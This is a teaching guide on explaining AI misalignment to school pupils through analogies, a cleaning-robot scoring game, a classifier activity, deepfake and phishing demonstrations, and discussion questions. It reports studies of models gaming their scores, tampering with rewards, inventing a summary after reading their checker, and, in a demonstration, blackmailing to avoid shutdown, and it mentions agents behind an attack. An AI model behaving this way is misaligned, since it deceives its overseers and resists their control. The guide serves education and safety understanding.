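For a single lesson with a mixed group, the exam analogy followed by the Midas story is a good pair. Because the two are so different on the surface, it is easier to separate the idea they share from the details about exams and gold.

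### Do analogies smuggle in the conclusion?

Critics say that people who choose an analogy for AI have already assumed the answer. Someone who compares humans living alongside AI to gorillas living alongside humans assumes that AI will become far more capable than people and that nobody will control it, while calling AI a tool means assuming the opposite, since a hammer has no goals and stays where you put it.

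Experts disagree about these assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and described two sets of beliefs. Experts who saw AI as a tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. The other set included the beliefs that AI is an agent and that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. A speaker who uses either comparison without comment takes a side in this disagreement before giving any evidence.

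One reply is that nobody can avoid this entirely. Even a plain word like "software" suggests that AI is an ordinary product with ordinary bugs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a warning that phrases such as "AI thinks" and "alien intelligence" can mislead scientists as well as the public. It adds that no metaphor is a literal or complete description.

An analogy can explain an argument without being evidence for it. To find out whether an analogy is being used as explanation or as evidence, a teacher can ask the class to make the same claim without it. In the exam analogy, the claim is that developers can score only part of what they want, so a system can score well while doing something they don't want. That claim makes sense without the comparison to pupils, and real cases of specification gaming support it.

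The gorilla comparison works less well. Without the gorillas, Russell's argument is that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that we will build systems more intelligent than ourselves, so we face the problem of keeping power over them. Even if we accept every step, it follows only that we face a problem, but an audience picturing gorillas may well conclude that people will lose.

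The critics are largely right about the gorilla analogy, but their objections to the exam analogy are largely wrong. Teachers can still use the gorilla analogy if they pair it with a rival comparison, such as aircraft testing, and ask learners which differences matter most.

### Do metaphors change what people think?

Outside AI, metaphors can influence opinions without reversing them. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Law and order was the more popular response in both groups, but the "virus" group gave more weight to policies resembling public health than the "beast" group did.

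Metaphors can also affect how people judge a particular AI system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people read a metaphor that made a chatbot seem warm or cold, and competent or not, then planned a trip with what they thought was that chatbot. The metaphor influenced how they rated it afterwards, even though they had all been chatting with a human.

The most relevant experiment on views of AI in general found a much smaller effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, most of whom read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others described the same facts in terms of mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to most of the views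 measured, including views on whether humans might lose control of AI.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence on whether they had become more worried about loss of control was inconclusive. The articles also contained other material, so it is unclear how much the nuclear comparison contributed. The researchers also tested these changes only against the readers' earlier answers, not against the changes among people who read about chatbots or recommendation systems.

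The content of what people read seemed to matter more than human-like wording, at least after one sitting. This suggests teachers needn't correct themselves every time they say an AI system "thinks", though hearing such wording for years might have a larger effect.

It's still worth finding out which comparisons people already use. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of the public's own metaphors for AI, argues that these can reveal views people find hard to put into words. A speaker could start by asking everyone to finish the sentence "AI is like…". Someone who writes "a calculator" will need a different explanation from someone who writes "a burglar".

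None of these experiments tested whether an analogy helps people understand misalignment, and no published study seems to have done so. People may learn less from the Midas story than from a plain explanation, and explaining where an analogy fails may make no difference. For now, a teacher can only check whether people have understood by asking them about a new case that shares none of the analogies' surface details.

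## Demonstrations and classroom activities

An analogy can explain how an AI system might cheat, but listeners still have to take the speaker's word that it happens. A demonstration lets them see it for themselves, so they are likely to believe it, but they may also come to believe things that the demonstration didn't show.

### What a demonstration can show

A *demonstration* is something a group watches or takes part in that gives them evidence for a particular claim. If a teacher shows her class a fake video of the head teacher, she proves that a program can fake his face. She doesn't prove that pupils can't spot fakes. To test that, she would have to mix fake videos with real ones and count the right answers. The video also isn't evidence that fake videos are common.

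A teacher can plan a demonstration by finishing the sentence "They will have seen for themselves that…". A good ending, such as "a program can copy a face in a few seconds", is narrow enough for a single demonstration to support, whereas "AI is dangerous" is too broad.

One example shows that something can happen, but to show that it is likely, somebody has to count how often it happens in a known number of attempts under realistic conditions. Dice make this clear to almost any audience. If you roll a pair of dice and get two sixes, you have proved that it can happen, but you would have to roll many more times to find out that it happens about once in 36 rolls.

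CivAI, an American non-profit that uses live software to show people what AI can do, describes its evidence as "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". That is a fair description of evidence about what AI can do, since someone who has just made a fake picture of himself can't reasonably deny that it's possible. But he hasn't learned how many people make such pictures to hurt others, and the experience may be vivid enough to make him think he has.

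Researchers have the same difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, as only "weakly plausible". The rating rests on two studies. In one, researchers trained models on simple forms of cheating, and some of the models went on to tamper with their own reward in under 1% of tests in new settings. The training that led to this might never occur naturally, but further training meant to stop the tampering didn't eliminate it. The study is therefore good evidence that models can tamper with their reward, though we can't infer much from it about how often they will.

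### A cleaning-robot game

This game, played without computers, shows how a sensible-sounding rule can reward the wrong behaviour. The numbers are made up for illustration, and the teacher should say so at the start. The game suits pupils aged about eight and over and takes around 25 minutes. The class needs 13 balls of scrap paper, 12 loose sheets, a bin and a board for the scores.

1. Scatter 12 paper balls on the floor and put the other one in the bin. Explain that the robot's owner wants a clean room. Choose one pupil to be the robot and another to be its camera, standing where she can see the whole floor.
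2. Explain the first rule. The robot has 12 steps and earns a point for each piece of litter its camera no longer sees. Binning a piece takes three steps: pick it up, carry it, drop it in. Laying a sheet of paper over a piece takes one step.
3. Have the robot clean honestly. It bins four pieces and earns 4 points.
4. Put the litter back and ask how the robot could score more. When somebody suggests covering the litter, let a new robot try it. It earns 12 points, and the camera reports a spotless floor. Then lift the sheets.
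5. Reset the room and change the rule, so that the robot earns a point each time it bins a piece. Honest cleaning earns 4 points again. But the robot can also stand beside the bin, take out the piece that is already there and drop it back in. That takes only two steps because there is nothing to carry, so 12 steps earn 6 points.
6. Ask small groups to write a third rule and swap it with another group, who try to beat it.

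| Rule | What the robot does in 12 steps | Points | Pieces still on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point per piece the camera no longer sees | Bins litter | 4 | 8 |
| A point per piece the camera no longer sees | Covers litter | 12 | 12 |
| A point per piece binned | Bins litter | 4 | 8 |
| A point per piece binned | Rebins the same piece | 6 | 12 |

Under both rules, the robot with the higher score leaves more litter on the floor. Groups often find the third rule harder to write than they expected. Counting what is in the bin at the end stops the robot from scoring the same piece twice, but it could still tear one ball into five.

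A pupil may ask whether the robot could just cover its camera. The teacher should say yes, since that takes one step and earns 12 points. Covering the camera is also close to the original example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that closes its eyes because it is rewarded for not seeing messes, and one that makes extra work for itself because it is rewarded for cleaning them up. In a third version, the designer notices that a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, so the robot pours the bleach down the drain. The version with covers comes from *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Google Research's short announcement of the same research.

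Afterwards, the teacher can ask whether the robot broke any rule, what the owner forgot to ask for, and how he could have found out. The robot broke no rule, and some pupils will feel this is unfair to the owner, which is a good place to start the discussion. The teacher should then explain where the comparison fails, as with the exam analogy. The pupil playing the robot chose to exploit the score, but a trained system can do so without knowing it.

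Older students can look for the exact condition that makes a score exploitable. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a score is exploitable if it ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order to the owner. In the game, the owner prefers four pieces in the bin to 12 under paper, but the first rule gives three times as many points for the 12 under paper. In the paper's own example, a robot cleans a house where a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A simplified score can lead the robot to clean the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, instead of the kitchen, worth 3.

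The class can also play one round in which covering a piece takes four steps. Covering now earns only 3 points in 12 steps, so honest cleaning scores higher under the first rule, even though the rule is as badly written as before. If the company then builds a faster robot that can cover a piece in one step, covering scores higher again. This is a simple way to show why a score that worked for a weak system may fail for a more capable one.

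The game can't show that real AI systems cheat, let alone how often, because children played the robot and the teacher chose the number of steps so that cheating would win.

### Real systems that gamed their scores

The best-known real case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which human players try to finish quickly. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

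Rewards along the way often help a system learn, because it gets feedback before the end of a race. But DeepMind (2020) points out that these rewards can also change which strategy is best, and here the best strategy became going in circles. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) is a ready-made handout on the boat, with a question about what the case means for self-driving cars and other uses outside games.

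A teenager may reasonably object that this was a video game in 2016. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides newer cases, from eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, including summarising an article, but the file that should have described the summary task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, read the program that would check its work, found that it checked little more than the format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

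In another test, the model worked in sales and was short of its target on the last day of the quarter. It could reach the target only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belonged to a colleague. In a third test, which closely resembles the example of the shop's chatbot, a customer-service model had to give every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers checked whether it left the link out more often when customers were angry.

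Every leading model tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. The study also compared four pairs of models, before and after training that rewarded them for reasoning their way to correct answers. The later version in each pair cheated between 32% and 170% more.

Pupils often suggest telling the AI not to cheat, and the researchers tried this. Forbidding the specific trick reduced cheating to almost nothing in the sales test, but by less in the programming tests. It also meant knowing the trick in advance, and a real user often wouldn't. In the test with the missing article, giving models permission to skip a task they couldn't do cut the cheating rate to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the others. So people can reduce the problem, but the researchers didn't find a way to eliminate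 it.

These were short, artificial tasks, mostly with models from 2025, so a teacher shouldn't summarize the results as "AI cheats a third of the time". *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict its behavior in another.

The closest research to the classroom game is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). The researchers gave language models simple tasks on a grid. Each task had a score the model could see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In several tasks, leading models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one, without any special training. In one task, a model got a good hidden score only because it had misunderstood the situation, which shows that good behaviour in a test can be accidental.

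To connect these cases with the game, a teacher can give each group a card describing one case and ask what the makers wanted, what they scored the system on and what it did. These questions work for the boat, the missing article and the paper-covered litter, though the three cases have almost nothing else in common.

### A classifier that learns the background

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. In this activity, pupils train one that gives the right answers for the wrong reason. The activity suits children from about age ten and takes 40 minutes. The class needs a toy dog, a toy cat, a green cloth, a blue cloth, a computer with a camera, and software that trains an image classifier in a web browser, such as Google's Teachable Machine. Toys are better than volunteers because no child's face has to go into the program.

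1. Take about 30 photos of the dog on the green cloth and 30 of the cat on the blue cloth, from different angles. Keep the toys small in the picture. Don't mention the cloths.
2. Label the two sets "dog" and "cat" and train the program.
3. Test it with new photos of the dog on green and the cat on blue. Ask the class how sure they are that it can tell a dog from a cat.
4. Put the dog on the blue cloth. Let everyone write down a prediction before running the test.
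5. Take both toys away and show the program the bare blue cloth.
6. Ask pupils which photos they would add, then retrain the program and repeat the tests.

If the demonstration works, the program performs very well in step 3 but labels the dog a cat in step 4. It may also label the empty cloth a cat with high confidence, since it has only two labels. Adding photos of each toy on both cloths should improve its accuracy. The teacher needs to rehearse because nobody can control which pattern the program learns, and sometimes it learns to recognize the toys themselves. Smaller toys and brighter cloths make the mislabeling more likely.

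Afterwards, the teacher can ask who wrote the rule that blue means cat. Nobody did. The rule fitted every photo, so the automatic adjustments could settle on the cloth as easily as on the ears and whiskers. The teacher can then ask why step 3 didn't reveal the problem. The test photos had the same flaw as the training photos, so a program that had learned the wrong thing could still get full marks. Older pupils can look for the equivalent of the cloth in a more serious case. If a hospital trains a program to spot an illness, and most of the scans from ill patients come from one machine, the program might learn to recognise the machine.

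A class that isn't allowed to use AI tools can do this with cards. The teacher makes six cards showing a striped shell on sand, labelled "zib", and six showing a spotted shell on grass, labelled "tov". She then holds up a striped shell on grass. Some pupils will call it a zib because of the stripes and others a tov because of the grass, and both rules fit every card they have seen. Nonsense words work better than real ones because pupils already know what the real ones mean.

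The activity shows that a program can pass a test without having learned what its makers think it has. It doesn't show that professional systems confuse dogs with cats. The teacher used only 60 photos and picked them to mislead the program, whereas developers use far more and look for this kind of flaw.

*A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo, 2025) describes a related set of lessons for ten-year-olds. Pupils first use an online exercise, AI for Oceans, to train a program to recognise fish, and see what happens if someone labels an apple as a fish. Then, without computers, they work out rules for recognising a family of cartoon monsters and test the rules on monsters they haven't seen. Some rules fit the first monsters but fail on the new ones, a problem computer scientists call overfitting.

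The opening lesson of their course needs care because it presents computers as following precise human instructions and attributes AI errors to flaws in human design. The cloth activity is a good correction because, although a person chose the bad photos, nobody told the program to look at the cloth.

### The map of the world

The trainer in Charleston, Amanda Bickerstaff, typed "create a map of the world" into an AI tool in front of an auditorium of teachers and principals. According to Gecker and Bynum, the map labeled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and put "Africa" where Libya should be. Dozens of other names were wrong, and some were gibberish. The audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff recommended the exercise to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

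Her demonstration can easily become a 20-minute activity in which pupils do more. It needs a screen, an image generator that the teacher operates, some atlases, and a flawed map saved earlier with the date and the name of the program.

1. Ask pupils to write down how many of ten named countries they expect the program to label correctly.
2. Type the request and display the map.
3. Give each group a continent to check against an atlas, and count the correct and incorrect labels.
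4. Ask a chatbot to list the countries of Africa in words, and check that list as well.

The saved map matters because image programs are improving quickly, and a new one might draw a map with almost no mistakes. If that happens, the teacher should show both maps and ask what has changed. Hiding the better map would mislead pupils, and they could quickly find out at home.

Step 4 stops the class from wrongly concluding from the map that AI is bad at geography or at anything else. The chatbot will probably get most or all of the list right, so pupils have to explain how AI can write "Mali" correctly in a list and "Mail" on a map. Part of the answer is that an image generator learns to produce pictures that look like the ones in its training data, so its lettering can look right at a glance and still be nonsense. The map is evidence that a polished result can be badly wrong.

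Education Week's opinion article *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?* (2026) suggests a text-only version in which the whole class asks a chatbot the same question. At a workshop in Texas, students asked ChatGPT whether Daniel Waldo, who lived to 101, had voted for both George Washington and Abraham Lincoln. Some got a yes and others a no, because chatbots produce their answers partly by chance. A follow-up question cleared up the disagreement. Waldo lived in Connecticut, where only electors chosen by the legislature voted in the first presidential elections.

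The Waldo exercise teaches pupils that errors happen and what to do about them. The article recommends asking for sources, asking a second question and judging whether the sources are credible. Pupils badly need this teaching if the survey the article cites is right. In that survey, seven in ten American teenagers relied on AI for schoolwork, but only 26% said anyone had taught them how to tell whether a chatbot's information was accurate.

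### A fake picture of yourself, or a message written for you

CivAI's demonstrations show how people can use AI to harm others. CivAI's *Introducing the Deepfake Sandbox* presents a web page that makes a deepfake picture of the visitor in about five seconds, then discusses harms such as sexual images made without consent and the loss of trust in genuine videos. In live briefings for officials, CivAI has also shown phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or handing over information. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that CivAI personalised these emails with details from sources such as LinkedIn profiles.

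Josh Lowenthal, a member of California's state assembly, let CivAI use his likeness at one of these events. He called the copies of his voice and face "strikingly accurate" and the presentation a wake-up call. Michael Moore, responsible for information security in the office that oversees Arizona's elections, used CivAI's tool to train county election officials. He told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." Moore may well be right, but neither man's remark is evidence that people protect themselves better after seeing the demonstration.

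With adults, the session leader aims to show how quickly a stranger could make a convincing fake. The leader needs a screen, a suitable program and a volunteer.

1. Ask for the volunteer in private, several days earlier. Explain what the picture will show, which company's program will process the photo and who will see the result.
2. Make the picture together before the session, and let the volunteer veto it or withdraw.
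3. On the day, tell the audience that they are about to see a fake picture of someone in the room, and that the person has agreed.
4. Show it beside the original photo. Keep it harmless, such as the volunteer on the summit of Everest.
5. Ask what somebody would need to make one of you, and where they would find it.
6. Give people one thing to do, such as agreeing a family code word, and delete the picture.

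In one demonstration, AI turns an ordinary photo of someone into a plausible picture of an event that never took place. A picture of the person on Everest shows this just as well as a humiliating one would. The leader shouldn't ask the audience for volunteers, because few people feel able to refuse in front of their neighbours. Nor should anyone surprise a grandmother with a copy of her grandson's voice crying for help, because although she would remember it, she might not come to another session.

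Children under 18 shouldn't make deepfakes of themselves or one another in a lesson, even if they want to. A 13-year-old can't easily say no when the rest of the class says yes, and her photo would go to an outside company. The lesson would also teach the whole class how to make deepfakes, which pupils could later use against each other after a falling-out. CivAI's announcement gives no minimum age for its sandbox, so schools have to set one. Someone in any class of teenagers may already be the subject of a fake nude, so the teacher should warn pupils about the topic beforehand, let them sit out without giving a reason, and know who can help if somebody is upset.

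A phishing message to a fictional character is a safer choice for pupils. CivAI offers an online demonstration with a celebrity or fictional character as the target. The teacher can also prepare and print a message, so nobody has to use an AI tool in class. For instance, an email to Sherlock Holmes might praise his last case, mention his violin and offer a refund on some strings if he follows a link before midnight.

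1. Give each pair the printed email and a pencil.
2. Ask them to underline every detail that is specific to Holmes and write beside it where a stranger could have found it.
3. Ask them to circle whatever is meant to make him hurry.
4. Have them decide how Holmes could check the offer without using the link or replying to the email.
5. Ask pupils to think, without telling anyone, about which details of their own lives a stranger could find as easily.

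The pupils see that ordinary facts make the email convincing, and that Holmes can defeat it by going to the shop's own website. They also notice that the email has no spelling mistakes, the warning sign many of their parents learned to look for.

Neither the picture nor the email shows how likely anyone in the room is to become a victim, or how often such tricks succeed. CivAI's sandbox ends with a timeline of possible future risks. A session leader who uses it should point out where the demonstration stops and the forecasts start, because visitors who have just seen their own face on a fake picture may accept the forecasts too easily.

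### What controlled studies have found

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of any of these four activities. The most relevant good evidence comes from lessons on how chatbots work and fail.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, and 40 had not. In the workshop, pupils discussed faulty answers, then worked in small groups to predict whether a question would get a good answer, try it out and improve it. Two days later, both groups worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

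Pupils from the workshop used the bad questions 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group (*d* = 0.80). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The study can't show whether the explanation or the practice produced the effect, or whether it lasted beyond two days.

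*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a more worrying result from a randomised experiment in Estonia. Nineteen students in their last year of school were given a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. Another 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then solved eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong for half of them.

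| | Read about limitations | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The first difference could easily be chance, but the second probably isn't. Students who read about ChatGPT's limitations became more suspicious without becoming better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 63% of the correct advice and 49% of the wrong advice, a gap of about 14 percentage points, compared with 25 points in the other group.

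These figures are rough because they come from only 36 students, and the students spent only about four minutes on the longer text. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce people's reliance on bad advice from AI, though the AI systems in those experiments weren't chatbots like ChatGPT.

Evidence on unplugged lessons is weaker. Carrisi and colleagues taught 31 ten-year-olds for eight hours over four days, mostly without computers. They report that pupils improved in using AI terms, describing features and explaining their reasoning. But only 23 pupils took the final test, and there was no comparison group, so practice or ordinary lessons might explain some of the improvement. They also cite an earlier study in which working with AI tools and robots did no more for pupils' computing skills than other activities did, so schools without computers may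 not be at much of a disadvantage.

Hands-on equipment hasn't yet been shown to help pupils learn. *Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (2026) reports on a two-day workshop in which pupils trained LEGO robots without writing code. Pupils rated their own understanding instead of taking a test. Their ratings rose on most questions, but not clearly on general knowledge of machine learning or on why data matters. The researchers think pupils may already have known about these two topics, and the sample was small.

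### Neither feeble nor unstoppable

People who laugh at "Sopth" may conclude that AI is stupid. They would then see little reason to worry about it, and perhaps little reason to check a chatbot that gets most things right. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a pilot that gave 30 high-school students hands-on experience of ChatGPT's limits, and argues that such teaching can reduce fear of AI. It may, but if students are less afraid because they think AI is too weak to do harm, the lesson has falsely reassured them.

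Demonstrations of AI's power can lead people to overestimate the danger. In one CivAI demonstration, visitors watch leading models reason about blackmail and carry it out to avoid shutdown. A fifteen-year-old could reasonably conclude that nobody can switch these systems off. She needs to know that the models were acting in a scenario, and that one run doesn't show how often they would do the same elsewhere.

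The remedy is to follow each demonstration with one that contradicts the false conclusion, preferably in the same lesson.

| Demonstration | False conclusion | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The map of the world | AI is useless. | Give a chatbot a hard question that it answers well, and check the answer. |
| A deepfake or phishing email | Nobody can protect themselves. | Practise the check that defeats it. |
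| Models that blackmail to avoid shutdown | Nobody can stop AI. | Discuss how people stopped the agents in July, and why it took so long to trace them. |
| The cleaning-robot game | A better rule will solve everything. | Let another group try to beat the better rule. |

The results from France and Estonia give some support to this. The Estonian students mostly read about limitations and became warier of good advice as well as bad. The French pupils also saw failures, but they practised judging answers too, and they became more selective, rejecting more of the bad questions and using the good ones about as often as the other group (74.4% against 79.2%, a difference that could be chance). The studies differ in age group, length and what they measured, so they can't prove that practice was the reason, and neither tested a demonstration of AI's power.

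Ray Knauer, a high-school teacher who attended the Charleston training, told Gecker and Bynum that he wanted a balance between scaring students away from AI and encouraging them to run to it. Showing AI's strengths and weaknesses in turn isn't enough for this, since a class could conclude only that AI is sometimes clever and sometimes stupid. Students also need to ask what the system learned from, what its makers scored it on and how anyone would notice a mistake.

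A teacher with time for only one activity could choose the classifier. Within 40 minutes, pupils see a program succeed and fail, and then improve it themselves.

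## Discussion questions and how to lead them

Pupils who have just seen a program mistake a toy dog for a cat will usually want to talk about it, and the teacher's first question largely decides what they discuss. Asking "Should we be scared of this?" will probably get some jokes and a show of hands. Asking "Who should be responsible if a hospital's program makes the same kind of mistake?" gets pupils to think again about what they saw.

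A good discussion question has more than one defensible answer, requires pupils to use something from the lesson, and doesn't assume a conclusion. "What is specification gaming?" is fine for a quiz, but it has only one right answer. "Would you like a robot at home?" has many answers, but pupils could have given any of them before the lesson. "What should governments do before it's too late?" assumes that a catastrophe is coming.

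Some questions seem open to debate but aren't. The break-in at Hugging Face is a matter of record, so asking a class to debate whether it happened would create unwarranted doubt. A teaching guide from CSUN, a university in California, recommends choosing issues with legitimate opposing viewpoints, and gives the sexual abuse of children as an example of an issue that has none. By that standard, a teacher shouldn't ask whether it is ever acceptable to make a fake nude of a classmate, but could ask what the school should do when a student makes one.

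### Five questions rewritten

Teachers can find ready-made discussion questions, but some of them are loaded. Michaelsen's *Lesson Plan* includes a set on AI and existential risk. One good question is whether the law should make AI companies calculate and publish the existential risks of their systems. Another, the second in the table below, is worded as if caution were the problem.

| Leading or frightening | Better | What changed |
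|---|---|---|
| "How will AI destroy us?" | "What would have to happen for people to lose control of AI, and which step seems least likely to you?" | The first version assumes the ending. With the second, a pupil can argue that it won't happen, but she has to say where the chain breaks. |
| "How can we ensure that caution doesn't become a barrier to innovation?" | "What, if anything, should a company have to show before it releases a more capable AI system?" | Pupils can now answer "nothing" or "a great deal". |
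| "We can always just switch it off, can't we?" | "When would it be easy to switch off an AI system, and when might it be hard?" | The first version asks for reassurance. The second needs the difference between a shop's chatbot and an agent that has copied itself. |
| "What would you do if AI meant you had five years to live?" | "Some experts fear extinction and others think it very unlikely. What evidence would move you towards one side?" | Pupils no longer have to imagine dying, and they need to know what the experts disagree about. |
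| "How would you feel if someone made a fake nude of you?" | "What should our school do in the first hour after a pupil reports a fake nude?" | Nobody has to picture it, or reveal that it has already happened to her. |

The words "if anything" in the second rewrite are important because they show pupils that "nothing" is an acceptable answer. The Close Up Foundation, which takes American school students to Washington to study government, uses similar wording when it asks "What actions (if any)" the government should take on climate change.

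### Ten questions to use

Nobody seems to have tested specific questions about AI risk on learners. The ten below meet the three conditions and rely on cases from earlier activities. The ninth is adapted from Michaelsen, and the tenth uses Close Up's wording.

| Idea | Question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line. | A chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice that nobody wrote into it. How much of the blame belongs to the company? | Should a company be allowed to sell a system whose behaviour it can't fully explain? Does it depend on the job? |
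| Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what we want. | The cleaning robot followed its rule. Did it cheat? | What should an app for teenagers be scored on, and how could it get a good score without helping them? |
| Skill at reaching goals does not bring good goals. | If an AI system understands exactly what we want, does that make us any safer? | For which jobs would you choose a mediocre assistant that never pursues the wrong goal over a brilliant one that sometimes does? |
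| A more capable and more independent system is harder to check. | Which jobs, if any, should an AI agent never do without a person approving each step? | OpenAI took a week after the July attack to trace it to its own agents. Had people lost control during that week? |
| Experts disagree about how bad this could get. | Should the law make AI companies publish their estimate of the chance that people lose control of their systems? | Experts disagree about extinction. What actions (if any) should governments take while they disagree? |

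When the class discusses the cleaning robot question, one pupil may say that the robot cheated because it knew the owner wanted a clean floor. Another may say that it did exactly what earned points, so the owner should blame himself. The teacher can ask the first pupil how we could tell what the robot "knew", and the second whether he would accept the same excuse from a human cleaner. To answer, both pupils have to separate the rule from its purpose, which is the aim of the question.

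If the room goes quiet, it helps to give people a minute to write something down and tell a neighbour before anyone speaks to the whole group. Talking to other learners seems worthwhile in itself. *How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?* (Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of 7,103 people aged 4 to 18 and found that peer interaction promoted learning better than the alternatives.

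### Arguing both sides

In *structured academic controversy*, pupils argue each side of a question before they say what they think. The version below fits into 50 minutes. A suitable question is "Should AI companies need a government licence before they train a more powerful system?"

1. Put pupils in groups of four and split each group into two pairs. Toss a coin to decide which pair argues for licences. (5 minutes)
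2. Give each pair a page of evidence for its side. They read it and choose their best reasons. (15 minutes)
3. One pair presents for two minutes while the other takes notes, then repeats the reasons back until the presenters agree that nothing is missing. The pairs then change roles. (10 minutes)
4. The pairs swap sides. Each now presents the case it has just heard, and adds a reason that the other pair didn't give. (10 minutes)
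5. Everyone drops the assigned roles and says what they really think. The group looks for a policy all four could accept, or writes down exactly what they still disagree about. (10 minutes)

A longer version for universities adds an open argument before the swap, in which each pair challenges the other's evidence. The pairs also do their own research.

Step 5 works for a policy question because people can agree on a compromise, such as licences for only the largest systems. It works badly for "Will AI cause human extinction?" If two pupils say 1% and two say 50%, they can agree on 25%, but they have no reason to think that 25% is closer to the truth.

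The strongest results come from the method's inventors. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) combined studies comparing the method with other ways of learning. Students who used it achieved more than those who debated (average effect size 0.40), those who hurried to agree (0.68) and those who studied alone (0.87). The average for debate comes from only six comparisons, and the largest advantage over debate, 1.35 for the quality of students' reasoning, comes from one. The inventors also warn that the method fails if students compete to win or attack one another personally. Pupils need to practise disagreeing with an idea while treating the person who holds it as competent, as in "I can see why that worries you, but I don't think a licence would stop it."

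Avery, Levy and Simmons found more mixed results in *Secondary Students and the Deliberation of Public Issues* (2014). They compared classes that held three of these discussions over six months, on issues such as compulsory voting and doctor-assisted suicide, with similar classes in the same schools that held none. The discussions didn't make pupils feel that they knew more about the issues. But the survey asked only whether they agreed that they knew a lot, and pupils who had learned how complicated the issues were might not have agreed. When the researchers asked about school uniforms, which the classes hadn't discussed, these pupils gave more reasons than the others for the side they disagreed with. That is close to what a teacher wants from a lesson on a disputed risk. The study doesn't prove that the discussions caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign classes at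 random and asked about uniforms only at the end.

Pupils' opinions also moved closer together. Their variance fell from 4.04 to 2.29, while in the other classes it rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.85. In classes where at least 60% already shared a view, girls and pupils who didn't speak English at home were the most likely to move towards it. Avery and colleagues couldn't tell whether arguments had persuaded these pupils or whether they felt pressure to conform. Teachers have no reason to aim for agreement in a lesson on AI risk, so they should let groups finish divided. An anonymous poll beforehand can also show pupils with unusual opinions that they aren't alone.

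*Discussing Politics in Polarized Times* (McAvoy, McAvoy and colleagues, 2024), a later study of more than 400 students, reports that 67% of the high-school students in Maryland felt that others had respected their ideas. Only 20% said they had taken part more than usual, though their teachers already had training in leading discussions. One teacher described a boy who became furious about guns, then calmed down and apologised for breaking the rules of the activity.

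An ordinary debate is a poor choice here, although it's easier to organise. In a study of 165 high-school students, McAvoy and McAvoy compared team debates with small-group discussions aimed at agreement. The debates left students with more polarised views, and students reported less participation and more discomfort in them, though they enjoyed both activities about equally. The discussions weren't structured academic controversies, but they shared the aim of understanding the issue rather than beating the other team.

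### A line across the room

Facing History & Ourselves' *Barometer*, a guide for pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, describes an exercise in which people line up according to their opinion of a statement. The statement could be "A company should stop selling an AI system if it can't explain why the system does what it does." The exercise takes 15 to 20 minutes and needs only a clear strip of floor.

1. Make one end of the room "strongly agree" and the other "strongly disagree", then read the statement aloud twice.
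2. Give everyone a minute to think and write down a number from 1 to 5. NYIT, a university in New York, recommends writing the number first to avoid indecision, and it also makes people less likely to follow their friends.
3. Ask people to stand at their number.
4. Invite a reason from one end, then the other, then the middle. Anyone may move at any time without explaining why.
5. Add a complication, such as "The system finds cancers that doctors miss." Let people move again, and ask a few volunteers what changed their minds.

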